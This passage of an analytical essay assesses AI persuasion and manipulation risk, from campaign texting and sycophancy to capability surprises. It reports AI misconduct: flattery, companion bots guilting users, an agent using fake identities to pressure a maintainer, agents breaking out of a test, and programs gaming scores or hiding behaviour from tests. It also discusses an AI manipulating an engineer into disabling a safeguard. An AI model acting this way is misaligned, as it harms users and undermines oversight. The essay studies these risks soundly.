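long conversations. However, the two percentages have different origins. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* traces the 1.7 per cent to Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. The 10 to 20 per cent is a general claim by Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a Democratic firm that provides AI texting. In July, Santalucia had given rather different figures in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying* (2026), where 5 to 10 per cent of people replied and 10 to 20 per cent of those exchanged ten or more texts.

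Totals reported by campaigns and firms suggest a lower reply rate. They include figures from a Wisconsin Supreme Court race earlier in 2026, in which a group called Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

| Sender | Texts sent or people texted | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | about 400 | 1.7% |
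| Vector Political, by July | 2.5 million | 20,000 to 30,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Vector Political, later in the campaign | over 3 million | over 35,000 | about 1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts | over 1.1 million | over 10,000 | about 0.9% |

Santalucia's reply rate of 5 to 10 per cent may include people who replied only to ask the sender to stop. If the reply rate were 1 per cent, 100,000 texts would produce just 100 to 200 long conversations.

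Suppose, generously, that 170 to 340 long conversations each moved the voter by 10 attitude points, about as far as the better experiments did. If attitudes follow the bell curve used earlier for those experiments, about 15 per cent of these voters would cross the midpoint. That is 26 to 53 people for every 100,000 texts. Shorter conversations might add some more, and the total could decide a town council race.

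Campaigns also may not have used the most persuasive methods. Vector trained its agent in deep canvassing, which did worse in the 2025 experiments than a basic instruction to be persuasive. Some campaigns mainly wanted to learn what voters cared about. Software from another firm, Convos, scored each voter's support from 0 to 100 so that the campaign knew whom to contact again.

### Reading persuasion from the election results

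Tadepalli thinks the election results are the most compelling evidence that AI messages did not change minds. If they had, he argues, there should have been a late swing towards the side that sent them, and the polls would have missed part of it. Republicans paid for most of the AI advertisements, so they should have done better than their polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about 4 points in key races.

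The size of the polling error is not in doubt. Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026) also found an average error of about 4 points across 27 races for governor and the US Senate, but says it is much too early to name a cause. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) blames most of the error on turnout. He argues that pollsters reached the right people but wrongly predicted which of them would vote.

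Morris starts with the 2024 presidential election, which Donald Trump won by 1.5 points. The people who voted in 2026 had favoured Kamala Harris by about 5 points in 2024, so differences in turnout alone had moved the electorate about 6.5 points towards the Democrats. Morris had allowed for a shift of only 3 points in the turnout model for his own poll. The 3.5-point gap is about the size of the average polling miss across individual races.

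If Morris is right, Tadepalli's inference fails. The polling miss combines several things:

miss = turnout error + late changes of mind for other reasons + effect of AI messages.

Only the total polling error is known. If turnout errors had understated the Democrats by 4.5 points and AI advertisements had won half a point for the Republicans, the polls would have missed by the same 4 points. The advertisements could also have won votes weeks earlier, and the polls would already have counted those votes.

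Morris has some evidence on late changes of mind. In his last poll, 9 per cent of Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote planned to support Democrats for the House. In a survey of people who did vote, the figure was 7 per cent. The difference is in the direction Republican advertisements were pushing voters, but within the margin of error, and turnout or the campaign in general could explain it just as well.

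One can infer little about the chatbots' effect from which party did better than expected. Tadepalli's reasoning could even support the opposite conclusion, since Parsi and Vector were using conversational AI on behalf of Democrats, and Democrats beat their polls. But 35,000 conversations across the country could hardly have moved the national vote. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to run a randomised experiment like Kalla and Broockman's.

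The midterms make a very large effect unlikely. If an AI could reliably win over ordinary voters by text message, campaigns with millions of texts to send would probably have noticed and sent many more.

### The struggle for attention

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that AI's persuasive effects are smaller in elections than in experiments because persuading people is easier than getting their attention in the first place. Researchers get that attention by paying participants.

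In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Ohio, tried software that telephoned almost 1,000 voters in five minutes. Diemer said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn't* that nearly all of them hung up within seconds, when they heard a voice introduce itself as an AI volunteer. The calls ended too soon for the software's skill at arguing to matter much.

Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching that voter, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. Chen and colleagues derived these figures from survey experiments and a simulation, without running a real campaign. They also thought traditional methods were much easier to use on a large scale.

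The saving is modest because the conversation itself costs very little. If a campaign pays C to get one person to engage, and a share p of those people change their minds, each persuaded voter costs

C/p.

If C is $5 and the rate is 10 per cent, the cost is $50. Cheaper computing barely changes C, because most of that money is spent on getting people's attention. The cost would halve if the model were twice as persuasive or the audience were twice as easy to reach.

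Companies that run popular chatbots already have that audience, and an engineer who asks an AI for advice at work is already listening to it. So Simon's bottleneck does little to protect people from their own assistant, though it protects them well from a stranger's AI. Simon adds that people rarely abandon a view they already hold. This gives the engineer more protection, provided he recognises the advice as an attempt to change his mind.

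Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not protect people much. Diemer's voters used that knowledge to decide whether to listen. But participants in the *Nature* experiments on elections knew that they were talking to an AI, CBS News notes, and the conversations still changed their preferences. Santalucia describes a woman who knew she was texting a "digital assistant", yet after more than half an hour told it about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone before. The story comes from a man who sells the technology. Confiding in a chatbot is also different from obeying it, but what people confide would be useful to an AI looking for their weak points.

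### Covert accounts

Intelligence agencies and propagandists have fewer scruples than campaigns, so Tadepalli also looks at foreign influence operations. OpenAI has published reports on such operations since 2024. None of the five operations in its first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for an operation that provokes a policy response or calls for violence. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

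This is good evidence that fluent text is not enough to attract an audience. It is weaker evidence about what AI can do now, because the five operations used models from 2024 or earlier. OpenAI can also only report operations it has caught on its own service, which are probably among the clumsier ones.

The Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads, which matters less if an operation aims to build relationships. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on social media. Claude wrote their comments and decided when each persona should comment, like or share a post. None of the content went viral, but the accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users. Anthropic did not show that any of those users changed their minds.

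Tadepalli also says that, in his own experience, he sees many automated accounts online and no sign that they persuade anyone. He includes the hundreds of fake accounts that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell chips to China. Most people who use social media have probably also seen many bots that seem to persuade no one. However, people notice unconvincing bots much more easily than convincing ones, so few of the bots they notice will have persuaded anyone.

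An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich suggests that people can fail to notice when an AI is persuading them. Between late 2024 and early 2025, the researchers secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members state an opinion, invite others to dispute it, and give a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a piece for the research group Forethought, reports that the AI accounts reached the 98th percentile of users in a rough ranking by success.

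The researchers had not asked the forum's members for consent, and the forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Some comments drew on the other person's age, sex and politics, as guessed from their past posts. Members only found out when the moderators told them in April 2025. They had been arguing about painful subjects with invented people and had no chance to weigh that risk beforehand. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

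The results are available only in outline, without peer review or the data needed to check them. Users of this forum had asked to hear opposing arguments, so the AI already had their attention. Many of the human users it outperformed were writing casual comments, whereas the AI wrote careful ones every time. A delta shows only that someone publicly said their view had shifted, perhaps on a minor point.

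Linch compares this result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated arguments written for the same kind of discussion. GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile there. The gap between the 78th and 98th percentiles is considerable, since on a bell curve they are 0.8 and 2.1 standard deviations above the average. Linch sees it as a sign that formal tests underestimate what AI can do. That may be right, but grading an argument is a different judgement from deciding whether you agree with it, as the users did. The Zurich accounts could also win sympathy with false life stories, and nobody tested how well the accounts would have done without these stories.

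The method was old, since people have always lied about their experiences to win arguments. It still got past thousands of readers who enjoy finding flaws in what others write, because they were checking the argument rather than the speaker's account of their own experiences.

### An overall assessment from October 2026

Linch uses "persuasion" broadly, to include deception, building relationships, attracting attention and founding ideologies as well as winning arguments. Linch's best guess is that AI's overall persuasive ability in September 2026 was between that of the median person and that of the median professional, such as a salesperson or diplomat doing their own job. That is two levels below "genuinely superhuman persuasion" on Linch's scale, with the best human persuaders in between.

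Experiments point to the upper end of the range, and Linch thinks researchers and users may not be getting the most out of the latest models. But AI persuasion in the world seems to have less effect, reach fewer people and happen less often than one would expect if AI had matched professionals. Linch gives this general impression more weight than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

Judging influence by its observed effects is generally reasonable, but it mixes ability with opportunity. AI companies have restricted some political uses of their models, few campaigns have tried conversational AI seriously, and many people would rather not hear from a machine. These limits would keep the observed effects small even if the models were very good at persuasion.

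The average over so many skills is also a poor guide to any one of them. An AI might do worse than Linch's ranking suggests at founding a political movement, but much better at convincing an engineer in writing with technical facts he has no time to check, because AI systems beat champion debaters at a similar task.

### An update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Within days, users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and congratulating people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

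OpenAI later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened another part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, though some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update.

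Nobody at OpenAI set out to make the model manipulative. Researchers had already warned that training on user feedback could have this effect, and people's weakness for flattery has long been known. But the company did not foresee that this particular update would lead the model to exploit that weakness, in a product that around 500 million people used each week. No one has published an estimate of how many people made a worse decision because of the update, so the extent of its harm is unknown.

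Experiments have since shown that sycophancy can change people's judgement. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran preregistered studies with more than 1,600 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with an AI. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They rated these answers as better and trusted the model more. The researchers assigned the answers at random, so the flattery must have caused these differences. Its effect on what people later did is less certain, since the researchers mainly measured intentions.

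When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some of them described the loss of a friend. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which would be hundreds of thousands of people among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

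Some of the customers who protested preferred GPT-4o's writing or disliked sudden changes to a tool they relied on, so the protest does not measure attachment. There is also no evidence that the model was trying to keep itself in use. Still, a company reversed a decision about which AI to run because customers had become fond of one. Such customers would help an AI that was trying to stay in use, and winning their affection might be easier than persuading a single engineer to break a rule.

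### Delusions after long conversations

Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* reported in August 2025 on Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. After asking ChatGPT a simple question about the number pi, he spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing with it what he came to believe was a revolutionary mathematical discovery. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the idea was real, and it kept reassuring him. He began warning government agencies about dangers he thought the discovery had revealed. He recovered after describing the idea to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not true.

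Most of this happened in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update, so the withdrawal did not solve the problem. It was reasonable for Brooks to keep asking for reassurance, and this would have been the right approach with an honest adviser, but he was asking the chatbot that had misled him to check its own claims. One independent opinion helped him more than asking the chatbot 50 times.

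Cases like this prove that it can happen, but not how often. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and the same share had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other two groups. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the figures could change as its methods improved.

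Around 0.3 per cent of people have schizophrenia, and many more have another condition that can involve psychosis or mania. Some of them would talk to ChatGPT during an episode even if it had no effect on them, so these conversations don't show that ChatGPT caused the episodes. Some families have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their relatives to kill themselves. OpenAI disputes this, and such cases depend on whether the person would have died anyway.

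Scott Alexander instead tried to estimate new cases by surveying more than 4,000 readers of his blog in 2025 about themselves and people close to them. He estimated a yearly rate of about 1 in 10,000 for a loose definition of psychosis linked to AI, and 1 in 100,000 for a strict one that left out people with earlier signs of illness. His readers are unusual, and they had to judge the cause themselves, so either figure could easily be several times too high or too low. If the stricter rate applied to 800 million people, there would be 8,000 cases a year.

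OpenAI could learn more than any outsider by comparing the same users before and after a model change. If signs of delusion rose after the April update among people who had shown none before, and fell when the company withdrew it, that would be strong evidence that the update caused them. OpenAI has not published such a comparison.

Without an experiment, it is also hard to tell whether heavy use makes people unhappy. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but people chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use rather than a result of it.

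### Companions that do not want you to leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers earn more when people keep talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School (2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes from users of six popular apps. The chatbots answered roughly 40 per cent of these with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something interesting they would miss. One of the six, a wellbeing app, never did this, so such tactics are not inevitable in these products.

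The researchers then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After saying goodbye, people who received a manipulative farewell stayed engaged up to 14 times as much as those who received a neutral one. They stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger, and did not enjoy the conversation more. The researchers assigned the farewells at random, so the difference can be attributed to them. The behaviour is minor, as almost anyone will answer one more message. The tactics also made people angrier with the app and more inclined to give it up, so a company that looked only at the length of conversations would overestimate the tactics' value.

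It is not clear whether the companies designed these farewells or their models learned them from human writing or from training that rewarded long conversations. The farewells look the same to a user either way. On the four axes of manipulation, the incentive is obvious but the intent is uncertain.

Anthropic looked for more serious influence in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model sorted them, so that researchers did not have to read users' private messages. It looked for conversations that could leave someone with a false picture of reality, lead them to adopt value judgements that were not their own, or lead them to act against their values. The severe cases were rare:

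| Severe potential for | Rate | Implied number among 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| false beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| value judgements that are not one's own | about 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| actions against one's values | about 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

In typical examples, Claude confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy, labelled a partner abusive based on one side's account, or wrote complete messages for someone to send to a lover or relative. Users often asked for this and accepted it without question. Claude was not steering them towards a goal of its own.

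The rates count conversations, and the risk to a person depends on how many they have. If every conversation carried an independent 1 in 1,300 chance of a severe distortion of reality, someone who had 200 in a year would face a risk of

1 - (1 - 1/1,300)^200 = about 14 per cent.

The cases are probably concentrated among people who are isolated, in crisis or already deluded, which would make the risk much lower for most users and much higher for a few. The study also measured potential harm, and the researchers usually could not tell what people did next, although some came back and wrote that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted.

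Users rated these conversations higher than others. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's judgement or sent messages it had drafted, but not when they had come to hold a false belief. This makes sense, since people can see that a message has ruined a friendship, but they can't see that a belief is false while they still hold it. A company that relied on complaints would learn about harmful actions but miss the false beliefs.

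### An agent that invented identities

None of these chatbots was pursuing an aim of its own that required a particular person's help. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported a case that came closer. An AI agent under test had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, someone who decides which changes to accept into a program that others use, but the maintainer refused.

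People had used this approach before. From 2021, someone calling himself Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a program built into many computers. Other accounts, probably fake, complained to its overworked maintainer about slow progress and urged him to share control. He eventually did, and in early 2024 Jia Tan added a hidden back door, which a Microsoft engineer found by chance within weeks. The manipulators had spent more than two years on the effort, and Jia Tan's useful work probably did more to win the maintainer's trust than the complaints did.

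The agent's attempt therefore shows that it would use familiar methods of manipulation, but the attempt failed. One refusal is weak evidence of how the next maintainer would respond, and an agent that could contact hundreds of maintainers would not need a high success rate. On the other hand, each attempt leaves messages that a maintainer can publish, and this maintainer stopped the attempt simply by refusing, which did not require anyone to understand how the agent operated.

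### Effects too rare for an average

Elections, influence operations and cost estimates all measure how far AI moves people on average. Suppose an AI led 1 user in 100,000 to do something ruinous and had no effect on the rest. Even if it moved those people by the full 100 points on an attitude scale, the average would shift by

100/100,000 = 0.001 points,

which no survey could detect. An experiment with 10,000 participants would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including even one such person. Among 700 million weekly users, there would be 7,000.

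The weak results of the midterms are therefore compatible with strong effects on a small number of people. The cases of delusion suggest that such effects occur, but not that an AI could choose whom it affects. Brooks was not a target, and nobody could have predicted that he would be affected. An AI that had to manipulate a particular engineer would succeed only if he happened to be susceptible, or if it had learned how to make him so.

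These unplanned cases are the closest thing observed so far to an unforeseen route to influence. The weaknesses involved were familiar, such as the wish for approval and the tendency to trust a patient listener. But people had not prepared for a product that acted on those weaknesses in millions of private conversations at once, after passing its developer's tests and while its users rated it highly. Users exposed the flattery in GPT-4o within a few days because it was crude and they could compare screenshots. Brooks, who experienced his delusion alone, took three weeks to escape it.

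## Past capability surprises, and what they predict

If AI systems have often surprised the people who built them, nobody should be confident of foreseeing every way one might manipulate people. But it is easy to draw up a misleading list of surprises, because people remember the striking ones and forget the forecasts that came true. The word also covers three different things:

1. An ability that people expected arrives early.
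2. A system reaches a known goal by a method nobody expected.
3. A system turns out to have an ability nobody was aiming at.

If an AI can pose convincingly as a colleague sooner than expected, the employer of an engineer who looks after a safeguard will have less time to prepare. If the AI uses an unexpected method, it might get around the preparations the employer has already made. If it has an ability nobody was aiming for, it could use that ability on the engineer before anyone has tested it, because its developers would not have known to look for it.

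### Abilities that came early

The clearest recent case is in mathematics. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a new hardest tier, Tier 4, to its FrontierMath problems, and the best AI solved about 5 per cent of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved 13 per cent, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*) on a corrected set of 43 problems.

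Even people following the scores expected slower progress. In May 2026, forecasters on a small play-money market, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, thought the best score by the end of the year would probably be between 60 and 80 per cent. They put the chance of a score of 90 per cent or more at 4 per cent.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped its models much, since GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those problems and 55 per cent of the ones Epoch had held back. The corrections are a better reason for caution. Epoch fixed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and a model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. Suppose that 42 per cent of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and that GPT-5.4 Pro got no credit for any of them.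 Its score on the sound problems would then have been

38/0.58 = about 66 per cent.

Better marking could therefore explain much of the final rise, but not all of it.

Some groups record forecasts in advance, which allows a fairer test of forecasters than picking out past misses. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in a programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute concluded from scores published soon afterwards that this expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. The institute's later survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about the longest software tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time. The median expert expected these to grow from 1.5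 hours of human work to 3.4 by the end of 2026, slightly more than one doubling. Comparing that forecast with the actual result will show whether the panel still underestimates progress.

Computers can check answers in mathematics and programming, which makes it easier to train models in those fields. In the persuasion experiments, by contrast, a tenfold increase in training compute added less than 2 attitude points. Early progress in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that superhuman manipulation will also come early.

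Forecasters have also predicted advances too early. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. AI had become good at finding many conditions on scans, but radiologists also handle unusual cases and advise other doctors, and hospitals need someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly. In 1954, after a computer translated about 60 Russian sentences into English, one of the project's leaders thought machine translation might be in practical use within three to five years, but it took several decades.

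Both forecasters saw a machine do well at a narrow task and assumed it would go on to do a whole job. Someone could make the same mistake about persuasion by assuming an AI that wins typed arguments about pensions could soon talk a particular engineer into breaking a rule.

### Methods nobody expected

In March 2016 AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and experts came to admire the move. Vinge's principle would lead us to expect this from a stronger player. But AlphaGo also failed to anticipate one of Lee's moves. In the fourth game he made a move that it had rated just as unlikely, and he won.

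*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who breed computer programs. The researchers score each program automatically, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat this many times. Karl Sims, for example, scored simulated creatures by their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk. Instead they became tall and stiff, and gained speed by falling over. In another experiment, the computer scored programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the computer then gave it and its rivals perfect scores. In a contest on an unlimited noughts-and-crosses board, a program won many games by placing its mark extremely far away. Its opponents crashed because they ran out of memory trying to represent the larger board.

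These methods exploited a difference between what the researchers wanted and what they measured. Chatbots trained on users' ratings can similarly learn to flatter users instead of helping them.

One of the stories also bears on whether an AI might hide an ability from its developers. Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured its speed in a separate test and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying during it. When he made the test look like their normal environment, they evolved to use their faster method only some of the time, so some passed. He succeeded by tracking each family's speed outside the test. The organisms were tiny programs with no understanding of tests, so concealment can arise without intelligence or intent when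 a process removes whatever it detects and keeps the rest.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the experiments that went as expected. The collection therefore shows that such surprises occur in many laboratories, but not how often. The researchers also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an event was easy to predict. Most of the tricks seem obvious once explained, and an unforeseen manipulation might too.

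OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows how much practice an AI can need to find a new method. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two AI teams in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders scored when no seeker could see them, and the seekers scored otherwise. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place far from the shelter.

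Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million rounds, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let them move while holding a box, even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building their shelter.

Current language models can also find unexpected methods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked.

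### A hidden weakness in a superhuman player

The claim that an AI could manipulate people in unforeseen ways depends on people having weak points that nobody has noticed. The best evidence that even a highly skilled player can have such a weak point comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. One of these attackers won over 97 per cent of its games, even with KataGo playing far better than any human. The attacker was not good at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the stones.

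Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited this weakness. KataGo trained by playing against itself. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suspect that this kind of training caused the weakness, because an opponent that plays as KataGo does may never try the moves KataGo handles badly.

This weakens the sceptics' argument from evolution. People have become resistant to the tactics other people use to persuade them, but that may give them little protection against tactics no human would try. However, people face a wider variety of opponents than KataGo did.

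The attackers had advantages that an AI would not have over a person. They trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, which they could query as often as they liked and which did not learn from its losses. Without further training, the attacker that did so well against KataGo won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. An AI that had practised on a simulated engineer might likewise have much less success with the real one. But one of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games, understood the idea behind them, and used it without a computer's help to beat several of the top programs. A trick may therefore work much better against new targets if the attacker understands why it works.

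KataGo was hard to defend. Its developer added examples of the ring to its training, and it stopped losing to the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that won 91 per cent of its games against a later version by tricking it into giving away two stones. They then took KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which another new attacker won 81 per cent of its games with a variation on the ring. That attacker was trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used for the defender.

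People learn this lesson more easily. Tseng and colleagues say that it is easy to teach a novice to defend against the ring, and that the variations that defeated KataGo make little difference to a human. This gives some support to the argument that a warning would help people, provided someone figures out how a manipulation works and explains it.

### An ability nobody was aiming at

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that their language model GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions, without further training. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text, and nobody had set out to make it add. Yet the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly, while the next largest, with 13 billion, was right only about half the time. The ability to learn from examples was not a complete surprise, since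 the earlier GPT-2 had shown hints of it and OpenAI was looking for more.

Jason Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models have many "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and which no one could have predicted by extending the smaller models' results. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p, and that an answer of L digits counts only if they are all right. Its score is then

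p^L.

If a model must get all five digits of an answer right to score, a steady improvement in its chance of getting each digit right, from 50 to 90 per cent, raises its score from 3 to 59 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many of the sudden jumps in models' scores disappeared when they gave credit for partly correct answers.

Researchers now widely accept that the choice of score can create apparent jumps in ability, but they still disagree about whether it explains all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their general ability to predict text had passed a threshold, even when the score gave partial credit. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that giving smaller models extra training on a task could reveal an ability before it appeared in larger models, in the best cases ones trained with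 four times as much computing power. That would be a useful warning, but it might miss abilities that appear if a company's next model uses ten times as much.

The argument about scoring matters for manipulation because the outcome can be all-or-nothing, such as whether an engineer disables a safeguard. If all ten steps of a deception must work, an AI that manages each step 70 per cent of the time will succeed in about 3 per cent of its attempts. At 95 per cent a step, it will succeed in about 60 per cent. A tester who recorded only the final result might see almost nothing in one model and a dangerous ability in the next. A tester who scored each step, such as whether the AI kept its false identity consistent or chose a good moment to ask, could notice the improvement earlier.

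### Cicero and its human allies

Most of these surprises did not involve influencing anyone. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, seems at first to be an exception. It plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and they can break their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero played 40 online games anonymously, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than once. Many people took this as a sign that AI had learned to talk others into helping it.

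Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tested that interpretation in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), using 24 new games, of which Cicero won 20. Human players wrote down their intended moves before each round of negotiation, so the researchers could see when another player's suggestion changed them. Humans succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other humans, compared with 10.9 per cent for Cicero.

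The researchers also ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played one another and only some could send messages. The most useful form of communication gained a player 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and this gain could have been due to chance (-0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centres. Cicero was winning mainly by planning its moves well.

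The comparison is not quite fair to Cicero. The humans in these games knew they were facing a machine. They suspected 14 per cent of its messages of being lies, compared with 7 per cent of each other's, although Cicero broke its promises less often than they did. Each negotiation lasted only ten minutes, and the software that detected persuasion could miss an agreement players reached over several messages. Cicero also sent about twice as many messages per player as the humans did, which may have partly made up for its lower success rate. Its language model was tiny by today's standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what current models could do.

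Cicero's training is more informative than its results. In a two-player contest such as Go, a program can become superhuman by playing against itself, because a winning move works whatever the opponent expects. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this method can fail when the program needs allies. A program that was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy did badly in games with several humans, even when the games involved no conversation, because it did not play as they expected an ally to. Programs that learn to talk only by talking to each other may also develop a language no human understands.

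Meta trained Cicero to write by imitating 12.9 million messages from human games, and penalised its planning program for straying too far from human behaviour. This made Cicero a better partner but also discouraged the strange new strategies that self-play produces. An AI that needs people's trust would face the same trade-off, because behaviour no one has seen before is likely to make them suspicious.

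### Jumps outside AI

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Nine years later a team in Chicago started the first reactor. Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released, but he assumed there were no others. A psychologist who says that no message could make people act against their interests may be making the same mistake about methods of persuasion.

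However, Szilard's idea was of little use until he knew which element would sustain the reaction, and his first guesses were wrong. The answer came only after chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms in 1938 while looking for something else. Other scientists read about it within weeks. Even a brilliant idea needed years of experiments by people who published their results, so outsiders had some chance to see what was coming.

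Atomic power is famous because it was an exceptional jump in technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 technology trends to find out how common such jumps are. It counted a jump as large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Fifteen of the trends had one. Only ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, produced a large jump that clearly broke with the past. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* cautions that some of the data are unreliable and that the results depend on many judgements.

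Fifteen out of 38 is also too high as a general rate, because AI Impacts looked mainly at technologies that someone had suggested as likely examples. The LessWrong post *a prior for technological discontinuities* starts from a broader list of 50 technologies and estimates that about 4, or 8 per cent, would show a large and clear jump. Its author thinks even this may be too high.

A jump in a trend need not surprise anyone. The George Washington Bridge, another of the ten events, almost doubled the record for the longest span, but New Yorkers had watched it being built for four years. A surprise can also occur without a jump, as when AlphaGo's 37th move surprised observers but did not mark a jump in its strength. The 8 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating how likely manipulative ability is to leap ahead of its trend, but it is much less useful for estimating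 whether an AI will use a method nobody has thought of.
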